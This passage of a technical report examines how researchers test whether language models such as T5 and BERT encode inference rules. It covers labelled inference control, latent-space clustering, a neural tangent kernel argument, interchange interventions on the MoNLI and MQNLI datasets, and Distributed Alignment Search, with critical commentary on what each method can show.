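But the conclusions often have the right form without following from the premises. T5 produced "the blacktop is made of smooth surface" by replacing "asphalt concrete" with "smooth surface". The label requires a substitution, but the premises do not connect these terms in a way that permits this one. When asked for frame substitution, T5 produced "fruit is a kind of pumpkin" from the pumpkin premises. It seems to have learned the form of each type of conclusion better than the conditions that justify it.

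Some of these requests were impossible to satisfy. Neither pumpkin premise connects pumpkins to fruit, so no substitution was valid. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some premises support only one conclusion. Every training example came with a conclusion, so nothing in training taught the model to answer "nothing follows".

In the thesis *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models*, Zhang measured this kind of control across the EntailmentBank test set. T5 base generated conclusions for each pair of premises under various labels. ChatGPT-4o scored the conclusions 0.67 for consistency with the premises and 0.63 for matching the requested type, while GPT-4o-mini scored them 0.65 and 0.62.

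The consistency score is lenient, because a conclusion only has to avoid contradicting the premises. "A pumpkin is a kind of fruit" would pass, although it doesn't follow from the fact that pumpkins and fruit both contain seeds. The two scores also don't show how often a conclusion met both conditions. If they are shares of the outputs, anywhere from 30% to 63% of the conclusions could have met both.

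T5 large scored 0.91 for consistency when given the annotators' labels and 0.84 without labels. The lower score for T5 base may partly reflect its smaller size, but arbitrary labels probably also led it to conclusions that the premises do not support. Zhang warns that language models may judge logic unreliably and describes the manual check of their judgments as unsystematic.

### Compressing the premises into one vector

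T5's encoder gives the decoder a separate hidden state for every token, so information about the inference type could be in any of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore also built the T5 bottleneck, which compresses the encoder's output into a single vector of 768 numbers. To produce this vector, the model averages the encoder's final hidden states and passes the result through a small network. A linear layer then expands the vector into a series of token vectors, and the decoder attends to those instead of the original hidden states.

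This gives researchers a single place to look for the inference type, but it loses a lot of information. BLEU fell from 0.57 for ordinary T5 base to 0.35 for the bottleneck version, or 0.42 with the label placed before the premises. Both scores were still far better than those of the other single-vector models tested, which reached at most 0.15 without labels and 0.26 with them.

The lost information affects the outputs. Given the pumpkin premises and a request for conjunction, the bottleneck model wrote "a fruit contains seeds", leaving out the pumpkin. In another test, the premises were that sunlight is a kind of solar energy and that water and sunlight are resources for plants. Asked for argument substitution, ordinary T5 correctly applied the pattern and wrote "water and solar energy are resources for plants". The bottleneck model wrote "plants use water and sunlight to produce energy",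 a familiar statement that the premises do not imply. This output looks like the product of word associations, although the model was meant to make the rule easier to find.

Zhang's thesis examines whether the inference types form clusters in this space. A plot shows them partly separated, but Zhang had trained the space jointly with a linear classifier that predicted the type. A probe only reads a model's hidden states, but here training adjusted the encoder to make the types easier to tell apart whenever the classifier made a mistake. Some separation was therefore to be expected, and the encoder could have produced it by detecting phrases such as "is a kind of" and "if".

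### The argument from the neural tangent kernel

Zhang also gives a theoretical reason to expect separate rules. It concerns the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes, rather than its hidden states. The argument uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much training on one example affects a network's output on another.

Let *f*(*x*) be the network's output for input *x*, treated as a single number for simplicity. Its gradient ∇*f*(*x*) lists how much the output would change if we slightly increased each parameter. The kernel is the dot product of two gradients:

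Θ(*x*, *x′*) = ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x′*)

A training step on *x* moves the parameters along ∇*f*(*x*) by an amount that depends on the error and the learning rate. The output for *x′* then changes by approximately that amount times the kernel Θ(*x*, *x′*). If the kernel is zero, training on *x* has no immediate effect on the output for *x′*.

Suppose a network has only three parameters. Two substitution examples have gradients (3, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0), and a conjunction example has gradient (0, 0, 4). The kernel between the two substitution examples is 7, so learning from one changes the output for the other. The kernel between either substitution example and the conjunction example is 0. The network handles substitution with its first two parameters and conjunction with the third, so each pattern has its own parameter subspace.

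Zhang applies this to a model that receives the inference type *π* as part of its input. The argument has four steps:

1. For each type, the kernel between two examples is Θ*π*(*x*, *x′*) = ∇*f*(*x*, *π*) · ∇*f*(*x′*, *π*).
2. If the network is infinitely wide, meaning that each layer has infinitely many units, training it is equivalent to a simpler method called kernel regression. The kernel determines which functions that method can learn.
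3. Each type has its own kernel and therefore its own space of functions.
4. If two types require different operations, their gradients will tend to point in different directions. Training on one type will then hardly affect the other.

The third step proves very little because it doesn't require *π* to be a rule. For instance, we could colour each example red or blue at random and define one kernel for the red examples and another for the blue ones. Two different kernels can also have overlapping function spaces.

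The conclusion therefore depends on the fourth step, which is mostly an assumption. The preprint of *Learning to Disentangle Latent Reasoning Rules with Language VAEs*, which makes the same argument, derives near-zero overlap for "idealised training", where each rule's data are distinct enough and the network has enough capacity. We would still need to find out whether real training meets those conditions.

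Complete separation would also be strange for some of these types, because Zhang and colleagues define property inheritance as a special case of argument substitution. A model that had learned to substitute one term for another should use some of the same parameters for both types, so their gradients should overlap.

Zhang tested the prediction on T5 small by measuring the cosine similarity between gradients, which compares their directions and ignores their lengths. Gradients from examples of the same type were more similar with the label in the encoder's input than without it. Zhang concludes that the label helps separate the types in parameter space. But the label also adds the same several words to every example of a type, and these shared words alone could make the gradients more similar. Repeating the measurement with random labels would show how much of the increase came from the shared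 words.

Zhang acknowledges that the theory assumes infinitely wide networks and that real ones may behave differently. This matters here because the kernel of an infinitely wide network stays fixed throughout training, while a real network's kernel can change. The experiments on variational autoencoders below suggest that gradients separate more when training puts more weight on identifying the rule, which the theory in its simplest form cannot explain.

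### Rules in a variational autoencoder

The final version of *Learning to Disentangle Latent Reasoning Rules with Language VAEs*, presented at AAAI 2026, extends the approach to three tasks. The mathematics task has seven operations, including differentiation and integration. The syllogism task has 24 valid forms, such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". The third task uses the EntailmentBank types.

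A variational autoencoder compresses its input into a short vector and generates text from it. Its encoder produces a range of likely vectors instead of a single one. Training samples from this range and penalises the encoder if the range strays too far from an expected one, called the prior. The model in this study has two BERT encoders and a vector of 32 numbers:

- The main encoder reads 12 solved examples that share the target's rule and resemble it in wording. It averages their vectors.
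- The prior encoder reads the name of the rule and the new premises. A linear classifier has to predict the rule from its vector.

Training minimises

reconstruction error + *β* · max(*λ*, KL) + *w* · classifier error

The KL penalty measures how far apart the two encoders' ranges are, *λ* sets its minimum, and *β* controls its strength. The important setting is the classifier weight *w*, which determines how strongly training separates the rules.

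The decoder is Qwen2.5-0.5B, which the researchers retrained completely. They tried three ways of giving it the vector *z*, and adding it to the attention query generally worked best:

softmax((*Q* + *z*)*Kᵀ*/√*d*)*V*

The model compares each token's query in *Q* with the keys in *K* to determine how much information to take from the values in *V*. (The number *d* is the size of these vectors.) Adding *z* to the query therefore changes which tokens the model attends to.

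With *w* at 1.0, sentence vectors clustered clearly by rule, and gradients from different rules were nearly perpendicular. With *w* at 0.1, the clusters faded and the gradients overlapped more. The researchers take this to mean that, without strong supervision, the network relies more on memorised word combinations than on rules.

That reading is plausible, and it counts against the idea that such models form rule clusters on their own. But the plots can't prove it, because they show only the few directions in which the vectors vary most, and the rule could be present in another direction. The input format given for the decoder also includes the name of the rule. If the decoder can get the rule from there, encoding it in *z* would add little.

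The accuracy scores make the results even harder to interpret. The table shows results for adding *z* to the query, alongside those for Qwen2.5 trained on the same tasks without *z*. The last column gives BLEU because the explanation task has no accuracy score.

| Model | Mathematics | Mathematics with new variables | Syllogisms | Explanations (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 without *z* | 38.0% | 1.9% | 70% | 0.66 |
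| Classifier weight 1.0 | 50.6% | 2.1% | 33% | 0.61 |
| Classifier weight 0.5 | 66.4% | 1.9% | 86% | 0.62 |
| No trainable prior | 38.9% | 2.0% | 92% | 0.64 |

The setting that produced clear clusters, a weight of 1.0, did by far the worst on syllogisms. Its accuracy was 33%, compared with 86% at a weight of 0.5 and 92% without the trainable prior (the part that the classifier supervises). The syllogism scores are reported to four decimal places but are all whole percentages, which suggests a test set of 100 items. With that few items, the gap between 86% and 92% could be chance, but the fall to 33% could not. So a model can apply the rules badly even when its space separates them well. On explanations, the task closest to our question, none of the versions with *z* matched Qwen2.5 without it.

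Supervision helped with mathematics, where a weight of 0.5 raised accuracy from 38.0% to 66.4%. But when the test used variables from a different set, accuracy stayed near 2% in every version, including those with strong supervision. The rule for differentiating a function is the same whether the variable is called *u* or *k*, so a model that had learned the rule in a general form would not fail almost completely after a change of letters. This is stronger evidence of memorisation than the fading clusters.

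The researchers wanted to build known rules into a latent space, not to study generalisation. They found that supervision can produce the clusters they wanted, and that the extra vector improves performance in some settings on data similar to the training data.

### Swapping token codes

Another way to obtain symbolic behaviour is to make the latent space more like a set of symbols. *Improving Semantic Control in Discrete Latent Spaces with Transformer Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (Zhang, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) does this by adding a codebook of 10,000 vectors to T5. The encoder produces a vector for each token, and the model replaces it with the nearest vector in the codebook. The decoder then reconstructs the sentence from these codebook vectors. Training moves the codebook vectors and the encoder's vectors towards each other, so that the replacement loses little information.

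The researchers used the codes to make substitutions. For the premises "a shark is a kind of fish" and "a fish is a kind of aquatic animal", they replaced the code for "fish" in the second with the code for "shark" from the first, and the decoder produced "a shark is a kind of aquatic animal". They did the same with verbs. From "to move something can mean to transfer something" and "flowing is a kind of movement for energy", they obtained "flowing is a kind of transfer of energy". The decoder used "transfer" as a noun, although it is a verb in the first premise.

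They also produced specifications, such as "dinosaurs are cold-blooded animals" from the premises that dinosaurs are animals and that they are cold-blooded. In one failed attempt, two premises about marine fossils should have led to the conclusion that fossils of water animals are found in mountains, but the output was "marine fossils are fossils of marine animals".

These experiments changed the model's internal state directly, so they are closer to a causal test than the cluster plots are. They show that the codes for *a* and *b* in the formula *G*[*a* := *b*] can be exchanged while the rest of *G* stays intact, which a model would need in order to perform substitution.

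But the researchers performed the inference themselves. They noticed that "fish" connected the two premises, and they chose which code to replace and where to put the new one. The model had learned only to reconstruct sentences, so the same kind of swap in a sentence about cars would presumably have produced "a shark has four wheels".

Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of the model to write conclusions, but the same kind of control failed. Given the premises that a human is a kind of object and that a child is a kind of young human, the model should conclude that a child is a kind of object. When they varied the code for a single word, the outputs included "a young object is a kind of child" and "a boy is a kind of young object". They suggest that the encoder had already completed the inference. If so, a code no longer represented one word of one premise, and changing it altered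 several parts of the conclusion.

Even in the reconstruction model, the codes were not clean symbols. The model used 24 different codes for the verb "is", depending on context, and plots of the latent space showed large overlaps between subjects, verbs and objects. The researchers conclude that an attention-based encoder naturally mixes these kinds of information.

### Built in or already there?

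The random colours from the kernel argument could serve as a useful control for all the experiments with labels. Suppose we gave every EntailmentBank step a random colour, put the colour's name in the encoder's input and trained a classifier to predict it. The encoder could copy the colour into its hidden states, and the steps would then cluster by colour. Gradients might also become more alike within each colour. Neither result would show that the colours are a property of the inferences, or that an ordinary transformer encodes them.

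The same objection applies to clusters of inference types, at least when the label is in the input or a classifier has shaped the space, but not to the changes in T5's output. A random colour label would give the model no consistent way to alter its conclusion, whereas a request for conjunction usually produces a conjunction. The control over output that Zhang and colleagues demonstrated is therefore better evidence of a learned pattern than the separation in latent space, which they present as their sign that the rule is encoded.

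Researchers could also test whether T5 learned each label as a general rule. For example, they could remove all conjunctions about plants from the training data and then ask the model for one. If T5 had learned a reusable operation, it should still join the premises correctly. Researchers could also train the model to reject some premises that do not support the requested inference type, then test it on new cases to see whether it had learned the conditions for an inference as well as its form.

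To find out what an ordinary transformer encodes, researchers would have to train it without the labels. They could train T5 on EntailmentBank's premises and conclusions, freeze it, and then use probes, with the usual controls, to look for the inference types. Zhang and colleagues have already trained a suitable T5 without labels. If its hidden states distinguished a valid substitution from a pair of premises that had the same phrases but no link, the distinction would have come from learning the task. The researchers could then replace those states with ones from another input and see whether the conclusion changed as the pattern predicts.

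## Swapping hidden states between inputs

An interchange intervention replaces a hidden state with the one the same network computed on another input. The swap gives a variable a definite new value, so a researcher can predict the network's next answer exactly if it follows the proposed rule, whereas erasure only lets them predict that some answers will get worse. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) used an early version of this method on NLI in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*.

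### The procedure

The prediction comes from a high-level causal model, a short algorithm with named variables. Geiger, Richardson and Potts wrote one for sentence pairs in which one noun replaces another, with or without "not":

```
relation ← is the premise's noun more specific or more general
           than the hypothesis's noun?
if the sentences contain "not": reverse relation
answer "entailment" if relation is now "more specific",
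       "neutral" if it is "more general"
```

This is natural logic with "not" as the only source of downward contexts. To find out whether a network stores the first value of *relation*, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Guess where the network stores it, for example in the hidden state of the hypothesis's noun at layer 3.
2. Run the network on one input, called the source, and save that hidden state.
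3. Run the network on another input, called the base, and overwrite the same hidden state with the saved one. The later layers continue from the altered state.
4. Run the algorithm on the base, but with *relation* set to its value for the source.
5. Compare the two answers. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the term "counterfactual label" for the algorithm's answer.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts illustrate this with the word pairs trees/elms and pugs/dogs. In example sentences written for this report, the base input has the premise "The painting does not show trees" and the hypothesis "The painting does not show elms". The correct label is entailment, because elms are trees and negation reverses the direction of entailment. The source input has the premise "The painting shows pugs" and the hypothesis "The painting shows dogs", which is also an entailment.

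The swap should change the base's relation from "more general" to "more specific". The base still contains "not", so the algorithm reverses the new relation and outputs "neutral". Neither input produces that label without the swap, so a network that outputs "neutral" after it cannot just be repeating the source's label. The table lists three more sources for the same base.

| Source | Source's own label | Relation copied | Predicted answer for the base |
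|---|---|---|---|
| Shows pugs → shows dogs | Entailment | More specific | Neutral |
| Does not show pugs → does not show dogs | Neutral | More specific | Neutral |
| Shows dogs → shows pugs | Neutral | More general | Entailment |
| Does not show dogs → does not show pugs | Entailment | More general | Entailment |

Passing all four tests rules out two possibilities. If the chosen location had no influence, the network would output "entailment" all four times. If the location stored the final label instead of the word relation, the outputs would match the second column.

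### Causal abstraction and interchange intervention accuracy

Let *N* be the network, *L* the location, *H* the algorithm and *X* the variable. Write *N*[*L* ← *s*](*b*) for the network's answer to base *b* after the researcher copies *L* from source *s*, and *H*[*X* ← *s*](*b*) for the algorithm's answer after the same change to *X*. For this variable and location, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

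*N*[*L* ← *s*](*b*) = *H*[*X* ← *s*](*b*) for every pair of inputs *b* and *s*.

The pairs include those where *b* and *s* are the same input. Such a swap changes nothing, so the definition also requires the network and the algorithm to agree on ordinary inputs. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) use this idea to define when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a complicated network, and they show that erasure and several other methods fit the same framework.

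Large networks rarely pass every test, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. For a set *D* of base and source pairs,

IIA = (1/|*D*|) Σ 1(*N*[*L* ← *s*](*b*) = *H*[*X* ← *s*](*b*)),

where 1(…) is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise.

A network can be right on every input and still fall short. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give the example of a tiny network that computes "and". Its inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it has two hidden units:

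*h*₁ = 0.45*x*₁ + 0.05*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.05*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂

The network outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are true and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network is always right. Suppose we think that *h*₁ stores the first input and *h*₂ the second. We take the base (0, 1), where *h*₂ is 0.5, and copy *h*₁ = 0.45 from the source (1, 0). The algorithm then has two true inputs and outputs "true", but the network's sum is 0.95, so it outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, which gives an IIA of 81.25%.

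Even units with no influence on the answer would score 75%, because the answer should stay the same in 24 of the 32 swaps. Only four of the eight swaps that should change the answer do so. Reporting the two groups separately is therefore more informative. Doan and colleagues report the lowest IIA across several kinds of swap, because the average can be high even when IIA is low for one kind.

A correct prediction about a swap is also stronger evidence when there are more possible answers. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes a network that adds three numbers, perhaps by adding the first two and then the third. If it does work this way, copying the partial sum from the source 4 + 5 + 6 into the base 1 + 3 + 5 should give 9 + 5 = 14. This is neither the base's answer (9) nor the source's (15), and a network damaged by the swap would be unlikely to produce it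 by accident. With only two labels, a network that answered at random would match the prediction half the time.

Even a perfect IIA can be uninformative if the algorithm specifies too little of the computation. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, to add three numbers. An algorithm whose only variable was the final total had perfect IIA at every layer, including layers where the model had not yet added anything. The swapped part of the state could carry all the information needed for the source's answer.

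### How the MoNLI dataset tests negation

To test their algorithm, Geiger, Richardson and Potts wrote MoNLI, a dataset based on SNLI sentences. They chose a noun in a sentence and looked up more general and more specific nouns in WordNet, a database of word meanings. They kept a replacement only if the new noun also occurred in SNLI's training data and the new sentence made sense. Each replacement produced two examples, one in each direction. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", but the reverse is neutral.

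MoNLI has 2,678 examples, half labeled entailment and half neutral. In 1,202 of them, the noun is within the scope of "not". All the nouns occur in SNLI, so unfamiliar vocabulary cannot explain the errors of a model trained on SNLI.

BERT trained on SNLI scored 94.4% on the examples without negation and 2.2% on those with it, so it almost always answered as if "not" were absent. SNLI provides little training on handling negation, since only 38 of its training examples have negation in both sentences. MultiNLI has about 18,000 such examples, but adding it to the training data barely changed the results, possibly because those examples don't require the model to reverse a word relation.

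Geiger and colleagues then trained BERT further on negated MoNLI examples, with no nouns shared between the training and test pairs. After this training, BERT scored 90.0% on the negated test examples, and its SNLI accuracy fell only slightly, from 90.8% to 90.5%.

This result is weaker evidence for a rule than it looks. The extra training and the test used only negated examples, so a model could do well by always reversing the word relation, without checking for "not". The test was also narrow, with "dog" and "building" accounting for 152 of its 200 examples. A bag-of-words model scored 95.5% after the same kind of training, although its SNLI accuracy fell from 78.9% to 65.9%. Geiger and colleagues also considered the behavioural evidence weak, so they looked inside BERT.

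### Searching BERT for the word relation

The search covered only three tokens: the first token, the premise's noun and the hypothesis's noun. With 12 layers, this gave 36 hidden states to consider.

Probes did little to narrow down the 36 hidden states. They predicted the word relation well from 34 of the states and the final label well from 32. The exceptions were all at the first token in early layers. At that token in layers 3 and 4, probes predicted the relation well but not the label, which suggested that BERT might store the relation there before combining it with negation.

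A different location, the hypothesis's noun at layer 3, looked most promising when Geiger and colleagues tried a random selection of swaps at each of the 36 locations. They then ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of MoNLI examples. Doing the same at all 36 locations would have taken more than 250 million.

BERT did not behave as predicted on all pairs of examples, so the researchers looked for sets of examples within which every swap gave the predicted answer. Each example can be pictured as a point, with a line between two points if swaps in both directions give the predicted answers. The researchers wanted groups in which every point has a line to every other. Finding the largest such group in a big network is impractical, so they used a shortcut that repeatedly removes the least connected example until all the remaining examples are connected to each other.

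The four largest reported groups contained 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. In the largest group, all of the more than 9,500 swaps between different examples had the predicted result. The search required some of the swaps in a group to change BERT's answer. Without this requirement, a location with no influence on the answer would have passed easily, because swaps between examples with the same word relation should not change it.

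If each pair had an independent 50% chance of working, the expected number of groups of any given size above 20 would be less than one in 100 million. That rules out pure chance, but real swaps are not independent. If a swap works with pugs and dogs, it will probably work with poodles and dogs too, which makes large groups more likely.

Replacing the layer 3 state at the hypothesis's noun changed the answer when the algorithm predicted a change and not otherwise, at least within these groups. Unlike the probe results, this is evidence for claim 3, that the model uses the information.

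### What "partially" means

The largest group is 3.7% of MoNLI, and the four together make up 9.1%. This is one reason the paper's title says that the models "partially" embed a theory of entailment and negation.

The percentages are minimums, so they don't show that BERT uses some other method on the remaining 91% of examples. Geiger and colleagues tested every pair at only one location, and their shortcut may have missed larger groups. BERT might also store the relation in different places for different sentences, or in only part of a hidden state, a possibility that later researchers tested with learned subspaces.

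Pîslar and colleagues found a clear case of a network whose intermediate steps depend on the input. Swaps showed that the first four layers of their GPT-2 model stored the three numbers separately, and that only the total remained by layer 11. Between those layers, no single algorithm with a partial sum fitted every input. An algorithm that starts by adding the first two numbers fitted best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right. They therefore assigned different algorithms to different inputs, but explaining more inputs lowered the IIA. Similarly, layer 3 of BERT may have contained the finished word relation for some sentences but not others.

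The largest group contains only 13 of MoNLI's 69 hyponyms (the more specific noun in each pair). Geiger and colleagues take this as a sign that the group reflects a coherent area of meaning rather than a random sample. That makes the finding more credible but less general. Under a general rule, the value "more specific" should transfer from a sentence about pugs to one about elms. If swaps only work reliably among related nouns, BERT has something closer to a separate variable for each area of meaning, and claim 4 remains open.

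### MQNLI and a tree of relations

MoNLI's algorithm has only one intermediate variable. In 2021, Geiger, Hanson Lu, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts applied the method to MQNLI, a synthetic dataset with a much more complex algorithm. MQNLI's sentences combine quantifiers, adjectives, adverbs and negation. For example, "Every baker happily eats some stale bread" contradicts "Some angry baker does not eat some bread", which here means that some angry baker eats no bread.

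The high-level model is a natural-logic tree. It compares matching words and then combines the results into relations between longer and longer phrases. For the bakers, it works roughly like this:

| Part compared | First sentence | Second sentence | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | stale bread | bread | The first is more specific |
| Verb | happily eats | eat | The first is more specific |
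| Verb and object | happily eats some stale bread | eat some bread | The first entails the second |
| With negation | happily eats some stale bread | does not eat some bread | Both cannot be true of the same baker |
| Whole sentence | every baker … | some angry baker … | Contradiction |

Each relation is a variable that a researcher can look for in the network. A BERT model trained on MQNLI reached about 90% accuracy, and swaps showed that it had learned parts of the tree, in particular a partial representation of the relations between matching phrases. A less accurate LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sentence one word at a time, showed no such structure. BERT therefore contained more of the algorithm, but comparing two very different networks can't show that this structure caused its higher accuracy.

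Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested the connection more directly by training BERT on the swaps. They matched the relation between the two verb phrases ("happily eats some stale bread" and "eat some bread") with the hidden states above the first sentence's verb. During training, they swapped these states between inputs and adjusted BERT until its answers matched the algorithm's. When they used layer 6 or later, both ordinary accuracy and IIA came close to 100%.

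For comparison, they trained another BERT on extra examples in which they had exchanged verb phrases between the sentences themselves, again with labels from the algorithm. This model also answered perfectly, but its IIA was very low. So BERT can solve MQNLI without storing this relation at the chosen location. It may store the relation elsewhere or solve the task in another way, but we cannot tell which from the low IIA.

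The high IIA shows that BERT can encode the variable, but not that ordinary training would lead it to do so. The same limitation applies to the clusters in models trained with inference labels.

### Problems with swapping whole vectors

These experiments on BERT replaced entire hidden states, which contain much more than one variable. At layer 3, the state of the hypothesis's noun probably still contains a lot of information about which noun it is. A swap might therefore replace the noun itself, and BERT would then compare the new noun with the premise.

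Suppose the base is "The painting shows pugs" → "The painting shows dogs", and the source is "The painting shows dogs" → "The painting shows poodles". If the swap copies the word relation, BERT's output should change from "entailment" to "neutral". But if it copies the noun "poodles", BERT will compare pugs with poodles and also output "neutral", so the swap succeeds in both cases.

Adding "not" to the base distinguishes the two explanations. The pair "The painting does not show pugs" → "The painting does not show dogs" is neutral. Copying the relation "more general" should change the answer to "entailment", while copying "poodles" should leave it neutral, because a painting without pugs may still show poodles. Counting these swaps separately would show how much of the success in the MoNLI groups comes from the relation.

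Another weakness is that researchers have to guess where the network stores a variable. A 20-token input to BERT has 240 hidden states, and a variable could occupy part of one or be spread over several. Stanford AI Lab describes the number of possible matches between variables and parts of a network as astronomically large. Probes can suggest locations to test, but on MoNLI they suggested nearly every location. Failing to find a variable is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it.

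The BERT models had also been trained on data labeled by the same algorithms the researchers were looking for. Before this extra training, BERT got only 2.2% of the negated MoNLI examples right, so it was very unlikely to have been applying the full algorithm to them. We can therefore learn little from the swaps about models without such training. Doan and colleagues make the same point about earlier causal studies of NLI, and chose to test Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini without training either model on the task.

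## Finding the part of the hidden state that carries a variable

Swapping a whole hidden state can transfer a noun along with the word relation, as the pugs and poodles example showed. If a variable occupies only a few directions of the vector, a researcher should replace only those directions. Researchers don't know them in advance, but *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), a method for learning them.

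### How DAS learns a subspace

The researcher starts with a high-level causal model *H* that has a variable *X*, then chooses a layer, a token and a number of directions *k*. Let *h*(*b*) and *h*(*s*) be the hidden states at that location for the base and the source, and let the columns of *B* be *k* perpendicular directions of length 1. The swap changes the base's hidden state to

*h′* = *h*(*b*) + *BBᵀ*(*h*(*s*) − *h*(*b*))

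Inside the subspace, *h′* is the same as the source's hidden state. Outside it, *h′* is still the base's.

At first, the directions in *B* are arbitrary. Training runs many swaps and adjusts *B* to minimise

−Σ log *P*(*H*[*X* ← *s*](*b*) | *h′*),

where *P* is the probability that the network gives, after the swap, to the answer the algorithm predicts. The network itself stays frozen. A probe learns directions that predict the value of *X*, whereas DAS learns directions that change the network's answer in the way *X* would.

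Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that computes "and" from two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its hidden units are

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

and it outputs "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. The network has rotated its inputs by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes the two. Suppose we want to copy the first input from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1). The algorithm then has two true inputs and outputs "true". The base's hidden state is (−0.34, 0.94) and the source's is (0.60, 1.28). Copying *h*₁ gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the network wrongly outputs "false".

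The direction *v* = (0.94, 0.34) isolates the first input, because *v·h* equals *x*₁ whatever *x*₂ is. This product is 0 for the base and 1 for the source, so the update adds *v* to the base's state. The new state is (0.60, 1.28), whose entries sum to 1.88, and the network outputs "true". The new state equals the source's because the two inputs differ only in their first number. Using (1, 0) as the source instead gives the same new state, so the network again outputs "true", although it outputs "false" for both the base and this source when they are run unchanged.

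DAS could start from the direction (1, 0), which means copying *h*₁. The first swap would then give the wrong answer and a large error, which turning the direction towards *v* would reduce. In BERT, where a hidden state has 768 numbers, adjusting the direction this way is far quicker than trying groups of units one by one. Geiger and colleagues estimate that an exhaustive search of one layer would take 2 × 10⁵⁸ seconds.

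DAS was the best method for locating causal variables in the 2025 *MIB* benchmark. Sparse autoencoders, which split hidden states into many rarely active features without using a high-level causal model, did no better there than single units. Later entries to the benchmark improved substantially by using non-linear methods, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

DAS searches so flexibly that it can also find variables the network doesn't use. Geiger and colleagues ran it on networks with random weights, which performed at chance. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that even in trained models, DAS can link two causally unrelated directions and still pass the test.

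### A word relation that turned out to be two words

Geiger and colleagues used DAS to re-examine MoNLI, where one noun replaces another and "not" reverses the label. In 2020, swapping whole hidden states had produced results that matched the algorithm on only part of the dataset. This time they trained a different BERT model on MultiNLI and then on MoNLI, until it answered every training and test item correctly. They searched only the first token's hidden states.

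They compared three algorithms, with these results when each variable had 256 directions:

| Variables in the algorithm | IIA at layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word relation and negation | 67% | 100% | 86% |
| Word relation only | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Identity of one noun | 88% | 96% | 88% |

These are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to train *B*. When the researchers aligned the variables with individual units instead, IIA was about 50%, no better than chance.

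Layer 9 therefore seemed to contain the two subspaces the algorithm required, one for negation and one for the word relation, but a subspace that held the two nouns themselves would also have passed the test. In this invented example, the base has the premise "The painting shows dogs" and the hypothesis "The painting shows animals", and the source has the premise "The painting shows toy poodles" and the hypothesis "The painting shows poodles". Both are entailments.

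| What the swap copies | What the later layers receive | Correct answer for the base |
|---|---|---|
| The word relation | "More specific", as before | Entailment |
| Both nouns | Toy poodles and poodles | Entailment |
| The hypothesis's noun only | Dogs and poodles | Neutral |

Copying both nouns also copies their relation, so the first two rows match for every possible source, and swapping the whole subspace can never distinguish them. The third row can distinguish them, because a subspace that stored only "more specific" would have no noun to copy.

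Geiger and colleagues therefore froze the directions they had found for the word relation and ran DAS again inside that subspace, looking for a part half its size that behaved like the identity of a single noun. They found one with an IIA of 97–98%. The subspace was, in their words, a "data structure" of two word identities, rather than the representation of the entailment relation it had appeared to be.

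"Identity" may be a slightly too strong word for what the subspace records. To keep the labels clear, the researchers always chose a new noun that was more general or more specific than the premise's noun, so a subspace that recorded only how general each noun was could have passed the same test. Even then, it would describe each noun separately, and the model would still have to compare them later.

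The second search covered only layer 9, so BERT may well compute the relation later, either between layers 9 and 11 or just before the classifier. It could do so by making a general comparison or by recalling pairs of nouns, and the swaps do not show which. In the original study, Geiger, Richardson and Potts argued that a model can only handle negation with new noun pairs if "the identity of the substituted words must be abstracted away". In the reanalysis, a model performed perfectly even though the words were still present late in the network, but that result came from a different BERT model and a different token.

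A perfect IIA for a relation is therefore not enough to support a claim about rules. The same problem would arise with the link in a substitution. Suppose the base contains "a heron is a kind of bird" and "a bird has feathers", and the source contains "a trout is a kind of fish" and "a fish has scales". Both contain the link, so copying it should change nothing. If the subspace instead holds the two category words, copying half of it would leave "bird" in one premise and "fish" in the other, and the model should answer "nothing follows". A researcher who swapped only the whole subspace would miss this.

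Not every relation can be broken down in this way. Geiger and colleagues also trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, meaning that the objects were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. DAS found subspaces that encoded whether the objects in each pair were equal, with an IIA of up to 100%. When the researchers searched the first pair's subspace for the identity of its first object, IIA stayed at 50–51%. So that subspace stored whether the objects were equal, but not which objects they were.

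### The Polarity Composition Hypothesis

Doan and colleagues applied DAS to NLI with negation, using models they had not trained on the task. The test sentences describe simple events, such as "Jack visited PlaceA" or "Jack did not visit PlaceA". Each prompt contains one or three assumptions and a claim, and the model has to answer T (the claim must be true), F (it must be false) or U (its truth cannot be determined).

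Each event has a content, its subject, verb and object, and a polarity *p*, which is +1 if the sentence affirms the event and −1 if it negates it. The proposed algorithm computes two variables for each assumption *i*:

- Matching, *mᵢ*, is 1 if the assumption and the claim have the same content and 0 otherwise.
- Relative polarity, *ρᵢ* = *pᵢ* × *p*(claim), is +1 if the polarities agree and −1 if they differ.

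It then adds up the products:

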